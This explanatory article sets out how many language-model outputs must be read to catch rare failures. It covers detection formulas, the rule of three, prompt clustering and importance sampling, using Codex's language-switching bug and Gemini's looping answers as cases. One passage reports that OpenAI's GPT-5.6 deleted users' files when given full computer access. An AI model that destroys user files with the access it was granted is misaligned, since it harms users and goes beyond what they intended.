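# How many model outputs must be read to find a rare failure

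## The basic calculation and what it assumes

Suppose an engineer suspects a fault in a language model, reads 100 of its responses and finds nothing wrong. The engineer can then rule out, with 95% confidence, a fault that affects more than about 3% of responses. An engineer who reads 100 responses has more than a one-in-three chance of missing a fault that affects 1 in 100, and about a 90% chance of missing one that affects 1 in 1,000.

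These figures all come from one short formula, which requires defining a few terms. An output is one response by the model to one prompt. A conversation often contains several outputs. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded 2,155 conversations between people and 20 different models. The median conversation had eight turns, or about four outputs, excluding the user's messages. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the large set of numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from one point in training, which an engineer can load later to generate outputs.

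Two kinds of bug matter here. An objective bug is a mistake in what training rewards, such as a reversed sign, that pushes the model towards text its makers wanted less of. A serving bug leaves the model's weights intact and is a mistake in the software that runs the finished model for users, such as a template that garbles the prompt, a wrong server setting, or arithmetic errors on one type of chip. Either kind can damage every output or only a few. The affected fraction, p, is the share of outputs that visibly show the bug when prompts are drawn in a stated way.

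### The chance of seeing a bug that is there

Take one output at random. It shows the bug with probability p, so it is clean with probability 1 − p. If a second output is independent of the first, the chance that both are clean is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and every further output multiplies the figure by 1 − p again. The chance that n outputs are all clean is therefore (1 − p)^n. What remains is the detection probability, the chance that the sample leads the reader to notice the bug:

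detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, the chance of a sample with no failures is 0.99 after one output, about 0.90 after ten and about 0.37 after a hundred. The engineer with 100 outputs therefore had a 63% chance of catching such a bug. That chance would have been 99.997% for a bug in 10% of outputs and about 9.5% for a bug in 0.1%.

*How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026), a guide for developers of language model applications, recommends reviewing at least 100 traces (complete records of single user sessions) and continuing until new traces reveal no new kinds of failure. This is sound advice for listing the common ways an application fails, but it is much less reliable for finding rare ones. Taken alone, 30 consecutive traces with no new kind of failure are still compatible with new kinds appearing in almost one trace in ten.

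To plan a sample, the engineer runs the formula the other way. Say the tolerable chance of missing the bug is 5%. Then n has to be large enough that

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln 0.05. Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1% this is −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.07, which rounds up to 299 outputs. The 5% chance of missing the failure is a choice. Bland's *Detecting a single event* does the same calculation for medical adverse events with a 10% chance of missing the event, and gets 229.1 cases for an event that happens once in 100.

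When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and ln 0.05 is very nearly −3, so n is about 3/p. That means reading 300 outputs for a bug that affects 1% of outputs, or 3,000 for one that affects 0.1%. This makes sense because a sample of 3/p outputs contains three affected outputs on average, and when the average is three, about 5% of samples contain none by chance.

The table gives the exact sample sizes, with the reading time at a pace of one output a minute.

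| Affected fraction (p) | Outputs for 95% detection | Reading time | Outputs for 99% detection | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 29 minutes | 44 | 44 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 5 hours | 459 | 7.7 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 hours | 4,603 | 77 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 499 hours | 46,050 | 768 hours |

Kaur (2026) reaches the same 95% figures for the three rarer rates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, which is about tests that try to provoke harmful answers from a model.

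Raising the level of assurance from 95% to 99% requires reading about 50% more outputs, but finding a bug that occurs in 0.1% of outputs rather than 1% requires reading ten times as many, whatever the level of assurance.

### What the reading costs

One output a minute is a reasonable working pace, though it suits short outputs better than long ones. AI Evals FAQ's *What's a minimum viable evaluation setup?* (2025) suggests spending 30 minutes on 20 to 50 outputs after any significant change to an application, or 36 to 90 seconds each. At those speeds, the 299 outputs for a 1% bug take 3 to 7.5 hours. Research on general reading speed suggests the slower pace for long outputs. Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019) pooled 190 studies and put the average silent reading rate for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, with most adults between 175 and 300. At the average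 rate, a 400-word answer takes about 1 minute 40 seconds to read, and 299 of them take more than eight hours, not counting time spent checking facts or running code.

Records of AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps, take even longer to read. Human reviewers for *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which examined fabricated information in industrial agent workflows, needed about 8 to 12 minutes per trajectory, the full record of one agent's attempt at a task. In *Counsel* (2026), annotators judged errors that other models had flagged in agent trajectories. They averaged about 20 minutes per task on one benchmark and 30 minutes on another, which involved code. If the bug appears in 1% of trajectories, reading 299 of them takes about 50 hours at 10 minutes each, or about 150 hours at 30 minutes each.

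For ordinary chat outputs, the reading in the first two rows of the table takes a morning or a day. The third row takes one full-time reader more than a week. The last takes three months at 40 hours a week, which a team would do only if the answer mattered a lot. Several readers can share the work only if they read different outputs, because ten people who all read the same 100 outputs have still sampled only 100.

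The number of outputs that must be read hardly depends on how many the model has produced, because the formula contains only p and n. Many people are surprised that a service with a billion responses a day needs about the same sample as one with ten thousand. The size of the pool matters only when the sample is a large part of it, and then the chance of missing the failure is slightly lower than the formula gives. In a log of 1,000 outputs of which 10 are affected, a reader who draws 299 without repeats has about a 3% chance of missing all ten, against 5% by the formula. *SignalCount* (2026), a system that estimates how many records in a collection meet some criterion, relies on this. It also samples without repeats, so its limits are conservative.

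### Why the average wait is a poor guide

An engineer may reason that a bug in one output per hundred should turn up after about 100 readings. As an average this is right. The reader always reads a first output, reads a second only if the first was clean (probability 1 − p), reads a third only if the first two were clean (probability (1 − p)^2), and so on. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of readings until the first hit:

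1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)^2 + … = 1/p

If a bug appears in a fraction p = 1% of outputs, a reader will find it after 100 outputs on average. Half of all readers would find it within 69 outputs, but a minority would read several hundred first, which pulls the average up. A reader who stops at the average has only about a 63% chance of finding the bug. This holds for any small p, because the chance of missing it, (1 − p)^(1/p), is close to 1/e, or 0.37. A 95% chance of finding the bug takes about three times the average number of outputs, and a 99% chance takes about 4.6 times.

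A user complaint may suggest that a fault occurs in about one output in a hundred. Someone might then read a hundred outputs, find no fault, and close the ticket. But if the fault does occur at that rate, a hundred outputs will contain no example of it more than a third of the time.

### What a clean sample shows

Once the reading is over, the engineer has a clean sample, one in which the reader found no affected output, and the question turns round. Now n is known and p is not. The usual method is to ask how large p could be before a clean sample became a surprise, and to take 5% as the mark of surprise. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the exact bound:

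upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 100 this is 2.95%. By the same approximation as before, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n independent outputs with no failure is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. It always gives a slightly higher figure than the exact bound, so it errs towards caution. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for samples above 30, and note that even at n = 20 it gives 15% where the exact answer is 14%.

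Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, showed how to put limits on a proportion from a random sample with any number of hits, and supplied charts for choosing a sample size. Theirs is still by far the most widely used exact interval, according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013). With one affected output in 100, their method puts p between about 0.03% and 5.4%. With none in 100, the formula reduces to the single line above. Thomas Louis published on this zero-hit case in 1981, and James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought the rule of three to doctors in 1983 in *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*

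Eypasch and his fellow surgeons applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations, none of which had recorded a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the upper bound on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%. They said it was premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend a procedure based on a single such series.

Published bounds for the same clean sample sometimes differ, usually because they use different conventions. For 100 clean cases, the rule of three gives 3%, while Bland's table gives 3.6% because it uses a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With no hits, the lower end is zero and cannot be wrong, so the interval actually gives 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains. *SignalCount* uses 90% confidence and would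 report 2.3% for the same 100 cases. All three figures are correct at their own confidence levels, so anyone who quotes such a bound should state the level.

If a bug affects 1% of outputs, the probability of detecting it in a sample of 299 is 95%. If an engineer reads 299 outputs and finds no failures, the upper bound on the affected fraction p is 1%, with 95% confidence. Neither figure supports the conclusion the engineer usually wants, that there is probably no bug at all, because that also depends on how likely a bug was before anyone started reading.

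In Clopper and Pearson's definition, the confidence percentage is how often the method gives a correct answer over repeated samples. It does not mean that this particular p has a 95% chance of lying below the bound. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much the two can differ, using an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first 167 patients given a new agent have no such reaction. The rule of three puts the new agent's risk at no more than 1.8%, a bound twelve times the known risk of the old one. If the two agents were equally risky, 167 patients in a row would still have no serious reaction about 78% of the time, so this result gives hardly any reason to prefer the new agent.

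To calculate a probability for the new agent's risk, Winkler and his co-authors had to add a prior, which is a judgement from outside the data. They supposed that the new agent was probably similar to the old one, with a 95% chance that its risk was less than five times as high. Combined with the 167 clean cases, this prior put the risk below 0.11% with 95% probability, a limit about sixteen times lower than the rule of three gives. Priors designed to carry no information gave limits from almost zero to 1.8%, depending on which one they chose. They conclude that analysts should state their prior knowledge openly and use it. For an engineer with no agreed prior, the rule of three has the advantage that everyone who computes it gets the same number, but it does not give the probability that p is small.

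### The assumptions

The calculation so far assumes that outputs are drawn at random, that a fixed share of them are failures, and that the reader recognizes every failure. Real models and readers depart from these assumptions in at least five ways. In each case the arithmetic stays the same, but n or p no longer means what the engineer thinks it means.

- The prompts are a random draw from the use that matters. A bug that garbles only Korean text has an affected fraction of zero on a test set in English, however many outputs the engineer reads. Kaur makes the point in general form: a clean result on one distribution of prompts puts no limit at all on the failure rate under another, unless something links the two. Deliberate selection has its uses. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, recommend searching for rare failures among traces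 with some telling signal, such as retries or unusual length, while keeping some random traces in every batch. But a clean batch of unusually long traces bounds the failure rate among unusually long traces, and only there.

- The outputs are independent of one another. The derivation multiplied 1 − p by itself n times, and that step is valid only if one clean output tells the reader nothing about the next. Ten outputs to each of ten prompts make 100 outputs, but if the bug depends on the prompt they may carry little more information than ten. The reader then has a smaller sample than the count suggests, and the true bound is looser than 3/n.

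- A single output is enough to reveal the failure. Gibberish in the middle of an answer gives itself away. A word that the model now uses twice as often as it did last month does not, since every output that contains it may be perfectly good English. For a change of that sort no output counts as a hit, p has no clear value, and the engineer has to compare two sets of outputs.

- The reader recognises an affected output when it appears. The formula counts affected outputs in the sample, and a tired reader on the two-hundredth answer of the day may pass over one. If readers catch only half of what they are shown, the n in the table has to double for rare bugs, and a clean sample may reflect the reader as much as the model.

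- The rate stays fixed while the reading goes on, and afterwards. A sample describes the model, the software and the traffic of the period it came from. Training changes the weights at every step, and engineers change serving software often, so a clean sample from Monday's checkpoint puts no limit on a bug that enters on Tuesday.

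## A bug in fewer than one session in 400: Codex switching languages in 2025

In the autumn of 2025, a serving bug caused Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing and editing code, to switch from one language to another partway through some answers. OpenAI later estimated that the bug had affected less than 0.25% of sessions. A session is one continuous piece of work between a user and the agent, and it can contain many messages.

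*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the Codex team found the bug. Public complaints that Codex was performing less well had increased around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September. The team saw "no immediate evidence" of a decline in its own use or in its main product metrics, but in late October it assigned some of its best engineers to investigate full time. They found several small faults rather than one large one, including older hardware that performed slightly worse, automatic summaries that made long sessions less accurate, and the language bug.

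Complaints about quality in general prompted the investigation. By Tibo's account, the engineers found the faulty code and only later confirmed that it explained the reports of language switching. User reports therefore helped show what the bug did, but no single complaint led the engineers directly to the code.

The bug was in constrained sampling. A language model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one. When the output has to follow a strict format so that another program can read it, the software first sets the probability of every invalid token to zero. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains the technique with JSON, a common data format. An opening curly brace is valid at the start of a JSON record but not halfway through the name of a field,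 so the software has to update the list of valid tokens after each draw.

In Codex, a subtle mistake in this machinery produced token sequences unlike those the model had learned from, and the model then had to continue from them. Tibo does not say what the mistake was. Wrongly excluding the most natural next token could have this effect.

Tibo's example is an answer about where a program uses a certain function. After several sentences of technical English, it switches to Korean for one sentence of sensible advice about what to change if the user removes the function. Anyone who reads the answer will notice the switch, but the work may be fine.

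### Why staff and metrics did not show it

Nearly all of OpenAI's engineers were using Codex by early October, according to OpenAI's *Codex is now generally available* (2025), which made them a large group of testers. Suppose there were a thousand of them and each ran two sessions a day. At a rate of 0.25%, about five of those 2,000 sessions would show the bug every day. But each engineer would see it only about once in 400 sessions, or 200 working days, and would have little reason to think a stray Korean sentence was more than a passing oddity. If the engineers who saw it didn't report it, no one would learn that it was happening about five times a day.

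The staff may also have been using different software from customers. One of the team's first steps was to move all internal use to the customers' setup. The engineers also removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn part of the software on or off for some users, and were working on 80 more. However much staff use the software, they won't encounter a bug in code that is switched off for them.

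If 80% of sessions normally succeed and the bug ruins every session it touches, the success rate drops to 79.8%. A service with millions of sessions can measure a drop that small, but the cause would be hard to identify. Daily use of Codex had grown more than tenfold since early August, and a change in who is using a product can easily move an average by more than 0.2 points. Tibo's colleagues learned more by breaking the figures down. They modelled how hourly user retention varied with hardware, software version and other features of each request, and the results supported their suspicion of the older machines.

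### What a random sample would have taken

OpenAI gave its figure in sessions, so for now the unit is a session that someone reads in full. The detection formula gives these results for the reported ceiling and for two lower rates consistent with it.

| Share of sessions affected | Chance of a hit in 30 sessions | Chance of a hit in 100 sessions | Sessions for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 7% | 22% | 1,197 |
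| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 1.5% | 5% | 5,990 |

The top row is the best case, because the true rate was below 0.25%. It also assumes that every affected session visibly switched language and that the reader always noticed. Reviewers have needed 10 to 30 minutes to read one record of an agent's work, so 1,197 sessions would take 200 to 600 hours. One full-time reader would need five to fifteen weeks to find a single example of a bug that nobody had yet confirmed.

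Husain and Shankar advise developers to review a diverse pool of at least 100 session traces and to annotate at least the first 30 by hand. The developer then asks an AI agent to search the rest of the pool for similar failures, and checks each suggestion. A developer who followed this advice on Codex sessions would have had at most a 7% chance of seeing the language bug in the first 30, so the agent would usually have had no example of it to search for.

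Reading 30 traces without finding a failure rules out only failure rates above about 9.5%. Reading 100 rules out only rates above about 3%, which is twelve times the upper limit on the Codex bug's rate. Both figures assume the traces were sampled at random, so they don't apply to a sample chosen for diversity.

The advice is meant for finding common failures with little reading, though, so this case is not a fair test of it. Reading thirty traces gives a 96% chance of seeing a failure that affects one session in ten, and reading a hundred gives a 99% chance of seeing one that affects one in twenty. For most applications, those are the failures to fix first, because repairing a fault in 10% of sessions helps forty times as many sessions as repairing one in 0.25%.

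Asking for diversity can also help with rare bugs. Suppose a bug affects 0.25% of sessions, all in one unusual workflow that makes up 1% of sessions and fails a quarter of the time. If the developer took ten of the 100 traces from that workflow, the chance of catching the bug would rise from 22% to 94%. This only works if the developer's categories happen to separate that workflow from the others.

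### Sessions or messages

The figure "less than 0.25%" is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts sessions or messages. Suppose 0.25% of sessions are affected, each session contains 50 messages from the model, and each affected session has one message that switches language. Then only 0.005% of messages, or one in 20,000, switch language. An engineer who drew messages at random from all sessions would need about 60,000 for a 95% chance of including one that switched.

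Counting sessions instead of messages gives a smaller number but doesn't reduce the reading, since 1,197 sessions of 50 messages contain 59,850 messages.

The two methods differ when a bug appears several times in the same session. If an affected session has ten bad messages, about 6,000 random messages are enough. A reader who reads whole sessions still needs 1,197 of them, because the first bad message already shows that the bug exists and the other nine add nothing to that. Reading a few messages from each of many sessions is therefore usually a better use of time.

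An engineer who reads single messages loses context. A Korean sentence is not an error if the user has been writing in Korean, so the engineer needs to see at least the user's request as well. Some failures, such as an agent forgetting an earlier instruction, only show over a longer stretch of the session.

The rate of a rare event can differ greatly depending on whether users or messages are counted. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These are features of the conversations rather than bugs, but the required sample size is calculated the same way. For a 95% chance of including at least one case, a random sample would need about 4,300 users, each with a full week of messages, or about 30,000 single messages.

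Some companies report how often a failure occurs without saying what unit they counted. In the summer of 2025, Google's Gemini models sometimes got stuck while working on a task and filled their answers with repeated self-insults. One answer contained the sentence "I am a disgrace" 86 times. Windows Central's *Google’s Gemini AI had a full-on meltdown while coding* quotes a Google DeepMind spokesperson as saying that the bug affected "less than 1 percent of Gemini traffic".

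Traffic could mean conversations, answers or tokens. If the bug affected 1% of answers, a random sample of 299 answers would have a 95% chance of including an affected one. But looping answers are long. If they are ten times as long as normal ones and make up 1% of tokens, they are only about 0.1% of answers, and the same chance requires a sample of about 3,000.

### Why user reports worked

Users already read their own sessions and know what they asked for. Most people who see a fault never report it, but a large service needs only a few who do. If a fraction p of sessions show the bug and a fraction r of the people affected report it, the chance that a session produces a report is p × r.

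*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) gives feedback rates of 0.5% to 5% for deployed language models. At the lowest rate, and with p at 0.25%, one session in 80,000 leads to a report of the bug, and about 240,000 sessions give a 95% chance of at least one report. No team could read that many sessions, but Codex probably passed that number quickly, since GPT-5-Codex processed more than 40 trillion tokens in its first three weeks. Even if an average session used ten million tokens, a deliberately high guess, there were four million sessions. If the bug was present throughout at its ceiling rate, 10,000 of them would have shown it and about 50 users would have reported it.

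Someone still has to find those 50 among all the other complaints. Here enrichment helps, the factor by which affected sessions are more common among the reports than in traffic as a whole. Suppose a user whose session shows the bug is k times as likely to send a report as any other user. Then

share of reports that involve the bug = p × k / (p × k + 1 − p)

According to Morandi and Viswanathan, negative feedback is typically 1.5 to 6 times as likely as positive feedback. With k = 6, the bug accounts for about 1.5% of reports, six times its share of sessions, and 201 reports give a 95% chance of including it. If an abrupt change of language is odd enough that k = 20, the bug accounts for 4.8% of reports, and 62 reports give the same chance. The Codex team was soon triaging more than 100 issues a day, helped by a new feedback command that let engineers trace a complaint to the exact hardware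 involved. At k = 6, one day's issues have a 78% chance of including the bug, and a working week's issues are almost certain to include it.

A good report also shows where the answer went wrong, so the engineer need not read all 50 messages. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how much such pointers help a model repair an answer. They planted errors in good answers. In one, they altered a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. They asked models to improve the answers, with or without a simulated user's comment on the error. A small model repaired 42.7% of the answers without the comment and 77.9% with it. A larger model repaired 86.3% without it and 95.6% with it.

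When the larger model had repaired the error only with the comment's help, an LLM judge (a language model that grades other models' outputs) preferred the repaired answer in just 54.6% of cases. It often picked the answer that was still wrong or called a tie. Comments from real users brought similar gains in repairs, but the automatic check of whether those repairs had worked agreed poorly with human annotators. An engineer who replaced user reports with an automatic grader would probably miss some faults that only the user could see.

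### What user reports cost

User reports come late because users have to encounter a bug before they can complain about it. Complaints about Codex were growing around 15 September, the team announced its plan on 24 October, and Tibo's account appeared a week later, when the fix for the language bug had not yet been released. Gemini's looping answers followed a similar timeline. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* dates the incident to 23 June, and Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* covers the first public explanation from a Google manager, on 7 August. Google may well have known about the failure before then, but users had already been seeing it for more than six weeks.

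Whether people report a failure also depends on how much it annoys them. In *Severe regression in GPT-5 Codex performance*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, most of the complaints are about speed, with small jobs taking 20 minutes, and none are about a change of language. If the damage is bad, a few reports can be enough to prompt an investigation. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated "a handful of reports" that its GPT-5.6 model had deleted users' files (statement reproduced in Willison 2026). It found that this mostly happened when users had given the model full access to their computer without protections. OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. A bug that made Codex write slightly slower programs could affect far more sessions than either of these problems and draw hardly any complaints.

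Many complaints are not about faults. Don-Yehiya and her co-authors had a model sort the negative comments in real conversations, and it classified only 47.9% as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. Much of the rest was personal preference, as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and later wanted it vegan. Even an accurate report may describe a symptom with several possible causes. In *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, another thread on the forum, users describe stray Chinese text from later models. One of them saw it only in long sessions. The cause could be the old bug, a new one or a tendency of the model, and it can't be identified from the text alone.

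Finally, the number of reports alone doesn't show how common a bug is. It determines only p × r, the share of sessions with the bug multiplied by the share of affected users who report it. Fifty reports from a million sessions could come from a bug in 0.25% of sessions that 2% of affected users report, a bug in 1% of sessions that 0.5% report, or a bug in 0.05% of sessions that 10% report.

Morandi and Viswanathan studied the same difficulty in estimating overall quality. They cite a deployed system where 34% of the feedback was positive, although a corrected estimate put the share of satisfactory interactions at 83%. In simulations, they came within 4 to 13 percentage points of the true quality by adding outside knowledge of how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. That is much closer than the raw feedback, but even a 4-point error is sixteen times the 0.25% ceiling on the Codex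 bug's rate, so a rate that low has to be measured another way. Once engineers know the cause, they can search the logs for every session that ran the faulty code, which is probably how OpenAI arrived at its ceiling.

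## Failures that cluster on a few prompts: the five-nines experiments of 2026

Many engineers test a model on a fixed set of prompts and generate several outputs for each, so their outputs may not be independent. How much this weakens the sample depends on whether the failure occurs at random or on the same few prompts every time.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that failures in simple arithmetic are often concentrated on a few prompts. "Five nines" means 99.999% success, or one failure in 100,000. The team turned nine word problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths questions, into templates with blanks for names, objects and numbers. One template asks how many blue golf balls a juggler has, given the total number of balls and two fractions. The team filled the blanks in different ways to make about 100,000 versions of each problem,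 and used a formula to calculate the correct answer to each version.

The five-nines experiments used three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b set to low reasoning effort (labeled gpt-oss-20b-low), and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered every prompt 16 to 40 times. The researchers then drew 4 to 24 of the stored answers and took a majority vote. A wrong winner or a tie counted as a failure.

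In the juggling template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b-low's failures came from prompts in which the second fraction was 2/7. The template allows 31 fractions, so only about 3% of the prompts had 2/7 in that position. In one of them, the model had to calculate 2/7 of 84, which is 24, and it answered 12. In a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures came from ratios with a single cup of water, which led the model to convert cups into teaspoons unnecessarily. In a problem about harvesting fruit, 81% of Gemini's failures involved a field of size 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. The names, drinks and places in the prompts had little effect on whether the models failed.

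Kim and colleagues measured the clustering with total variation distance, which here is the share of failures that would have to move to other values of a blank to spread them evenly. It is 0 when failures are already evenly spread and close to 1 when they all fall on one of many values. For the most uneven blank, the distance was above 0.5 in 14 of the 17 combinations of model and template they report at the largest vote sizes. The lowest, 0.21, was for Gemini on a popcorn problem that it got wrong 2.6% of the time.

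Voting makes failures look more clustered than they would to someone reading single outputs. A mistake the model makes once in 16 tries disappears in a vote, but a reader may well see it. On a problem about fog covering a city, raising the number of answers per vote from 4 to 16 cut Qwen's failure rate from 0.18% to 0.02% and raised the distance from 0.63 to 0.91. Single outputs therefore probably fail more often than these votes, with failures spread more evenly across prompts.

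A prompt that can make the model fail may not do so every time. One prompt asks for the combined length of the fish attached to a 1,276-foot dolphin, as a percentage of the dolphin's length. The answer is exactly 25, but three of Qwen's first five answers were wrong, two of them because the model rounded 0.25 to 0.2475 or 0.247.

### Many prompts or many outputs per prompt

Suppose a bug always appears on one prompt in 500 and never on the others. An engineer who reads one output for each of 1,000 random prompts finds it with probability 1 − 0.998^1000, or 86%. If the engineer instead reads ten outputs for each of 100 random prompts, the amount of reading is the same, but the probability falls to 1 − 0.998^100, or 18%, because at least one of the 100 prompts must trigger the bug.

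The table compares this bug with three others that also affect 0.2% of outputs. Each row assumes 1,000 outputs and a reader who recognises every failure.

| When the bug fires | 1,000 prompts, one output each | 100 prompts, ten outputs each | One prompt, 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always, on 1 prompt in 500 | 86% | 18% | 0.2% |
| Half the time, on 1 prompt in 250 | 86% | 33% | 0.4% |
| A tenth of the time, on 1 prompt in 50 | 86% | 73% | 2% |
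| At random, on every prompt | 86% | 86% | 86% |

The first column is the same throughout because taking one output per prompt keeps the draws independent, however the failures cluster. An engineer who doesn't know what kind of bug to expect should therefore use as many different prompts as possible. Reusing the same 100 prompts for every test is especially risky. With the bug in the top row, there is an 82% chance that none of them triggers it, in which case no number of outputs from those prompts will reveal it.

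Survey statisticians measure the loss from clustering with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of outputs per prompt, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two outputs to the same prompt, each scored 1 if it shows the bug and 0 if it doesn't. The correlation is 0 if one output's failure doesn't change the chance that another fails, and 1 if outputs to the same prompt always fail or succeed together.

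The formula comes from adding up variances. A single score has variance p(1 − p), so the total of m independent scores has variance m × p(1 − p). Correlation adds ρ × p(1 − p) for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of outputs. The variance of the total is then m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ], so correlation multiplies the variance by the part in square brackets.

Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the number of independent outputs that would measure the failure rate equally well. For the bug in the top row, ρ is 1 and the design effect with ten outputs per prompt is 10, so 1,000 outputs are equivalent to 100 independent ones. For a rare bug like those in the middle rows, ρ is almost equal to the chance that the bug occurs on a prompt that can trigger it. When that chance is a tenth, the design effect is about 1.9 and 1,000 outputs are equivalent to about 530 independent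 ones. Using this number slightly understates the chance of finding the bug, which is 65% for 530 independent outputs but 73% in the table.

If a sample contains no failures, the engineer cannot estimate ρ from it. The cautious choice is to assume that ρ is 1 and count prompts instead of outputs. If ten outputs from each of 100 prompts contain no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is then 3%, compared with 0.3% if the rule of three is applied to all 1,000 outputs.

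Prompts with different wording can also be effectively the same. In the juggling template, replacing Jamie with Alex changes the text but leaves the fraction that causes the failure. A thousand prompts that differ only in such details may be little better than one prompt repeated a thousand times.

If a bug is equally likely to occur on any prompt, reading repeated outputs from one prompt is as good a way to find it as reading outputs from new prompts. A faulty chip that occasionally corrupts a calculation could cause this kind of bug, if the server sends each request to a randomly chosen machine. Repeated outputs are also quicker to check, because the reader already knows the right answer. But the model must choose its words with some randomness. If it always picks the most likely token, the outputs will be almost identical unless the fault changes them.

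Repeats are also useful once somebody has seen a suspicious output. If the failure occurs half the time on that prompt, ten more outputs have only a 0.1% chance of missing it. If all ten are clean, the failure is probably rare even for that prompt. Repeats are needed too when the question is about a single prompt, such as how often a model gives dangerous instructions in answer to a particular request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* addresses this question. It criticizes current safety evaluations for looking for inputs that yield harmful outputs while neglecting the randomness in the model's answers to each input.

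### Drawing more prompts from where the failures are

Clustering makes repeated outputs less informative, but it can save work if the engineer knows where the failures are. Suppose 4% of prompts contain an awkward number and account for 80% of all failures, and the overall failure rate is 0.1%. The rate is then 2% among the awkward prompts and about 0.02% among the others. If the engineer takes half the sample from the awkward prompts, about 1% of the outputs will be failures. Reading 300 outputs then gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, whereas a random sample would need about 3,000 outputs for the same chance.

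The raw failure rate in this sample is ten times too high. Importance sampling corrects it by weighting each failure by the chance of drawing its prompt in a plain random sample, divided by the chance of drawing it under the new scheme. A failure on an awkward prompt has a weight of 4%/50%, or 0.08, and a failure on any other prompt has a weight of 96%/50%, or 1.92. In a sample of 1,000, the engineer can expect 10 failures from awkward prompts and about 0.1 from the others. The weighted total is 10 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 1.92, or about 1, and dividing by 1,000 gives the true rate of 0.1%.

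In this example, the number of outputs needed to find a failure falls by a factor of ten, but the number needed to measure the failure rate to a given precision falls by a factor of only about 2.2. A fifth of the failures still lie outside the awkward prompts, and each has a weight of 1.92, so the estimate changes a lot depending on whether the sample contains one of them.

The engineer rarely knows the awkward number beforehand, but can search for it by trial using the cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the 1990s for rare events in general. Kim and colleagues use the method as follows.

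1. Give every value of every blank in the template the same probability.
2. Fill in a batch of 500 to 100,000 prompts using these probabilities, run the model and grade the answers.
3. Keep only the failures.
4. For each blank, calculate what share of the failures had each value. Weight the failures as above, so that values the scheme already favours don't get extra credit.
5. Move each probability a tenth of the way towards the share from step 4.
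6. Go back to step 2, for ten rounds in all.
7. Mix in some plain random drawing, so that every prompt keeps a chance of selection, and estimate the failure rate with the weights. The plain random part makes up 10% to 50% of the final scheme.

Suppose the first batch from the juggling template contains one failure, in which the juggler is Jamie and the second fraction is 2/7. The probability of 2/7 rises from 3.2% to 0.9 × 3.2% + 0.1 × 100%, or 12.9%. The probability of Jamie, one of two names in the template, also rises, from 50% to 55%, but by coincidence. In later rounds, more failures with 2/7 will raise its probability further, while failures with Alex will bring Jamie's back towards 50%.

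If step 3 leaves no failures, the algorithm has no shares to calculate and carries the old probabilities into the next round unchanged. Every batch is therefore a plain random sample until the first failure appears, and the chance of seeing no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)^n, where p is the failure rate. The smallest version, with ten batches of 500 prompts, has a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if the rate is 0.1%, a 39% chance at 0.01%, and a 5% chance at the five-nines rate of 0.001%. A 95% chance at the five-nines rate requires about 300,000 graded votes, or 4.8 million outputs at 16 answers per vote.

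### What the savings measure

The largest reported saving was 156-fold, for Gemini on the harvest problem with votes of 16. Plain random sampling would need 156 times as many votes as the cross-entropy method, counting the method's trial rounds, to reach an equally narrow 99% confidence interval. The distances for field size and for fruit per unit of area were both at their maximum in this case, so nearly every failure must have had the same field size and the same fruit per unit of area, a combination found in only one of every 540 prompts.

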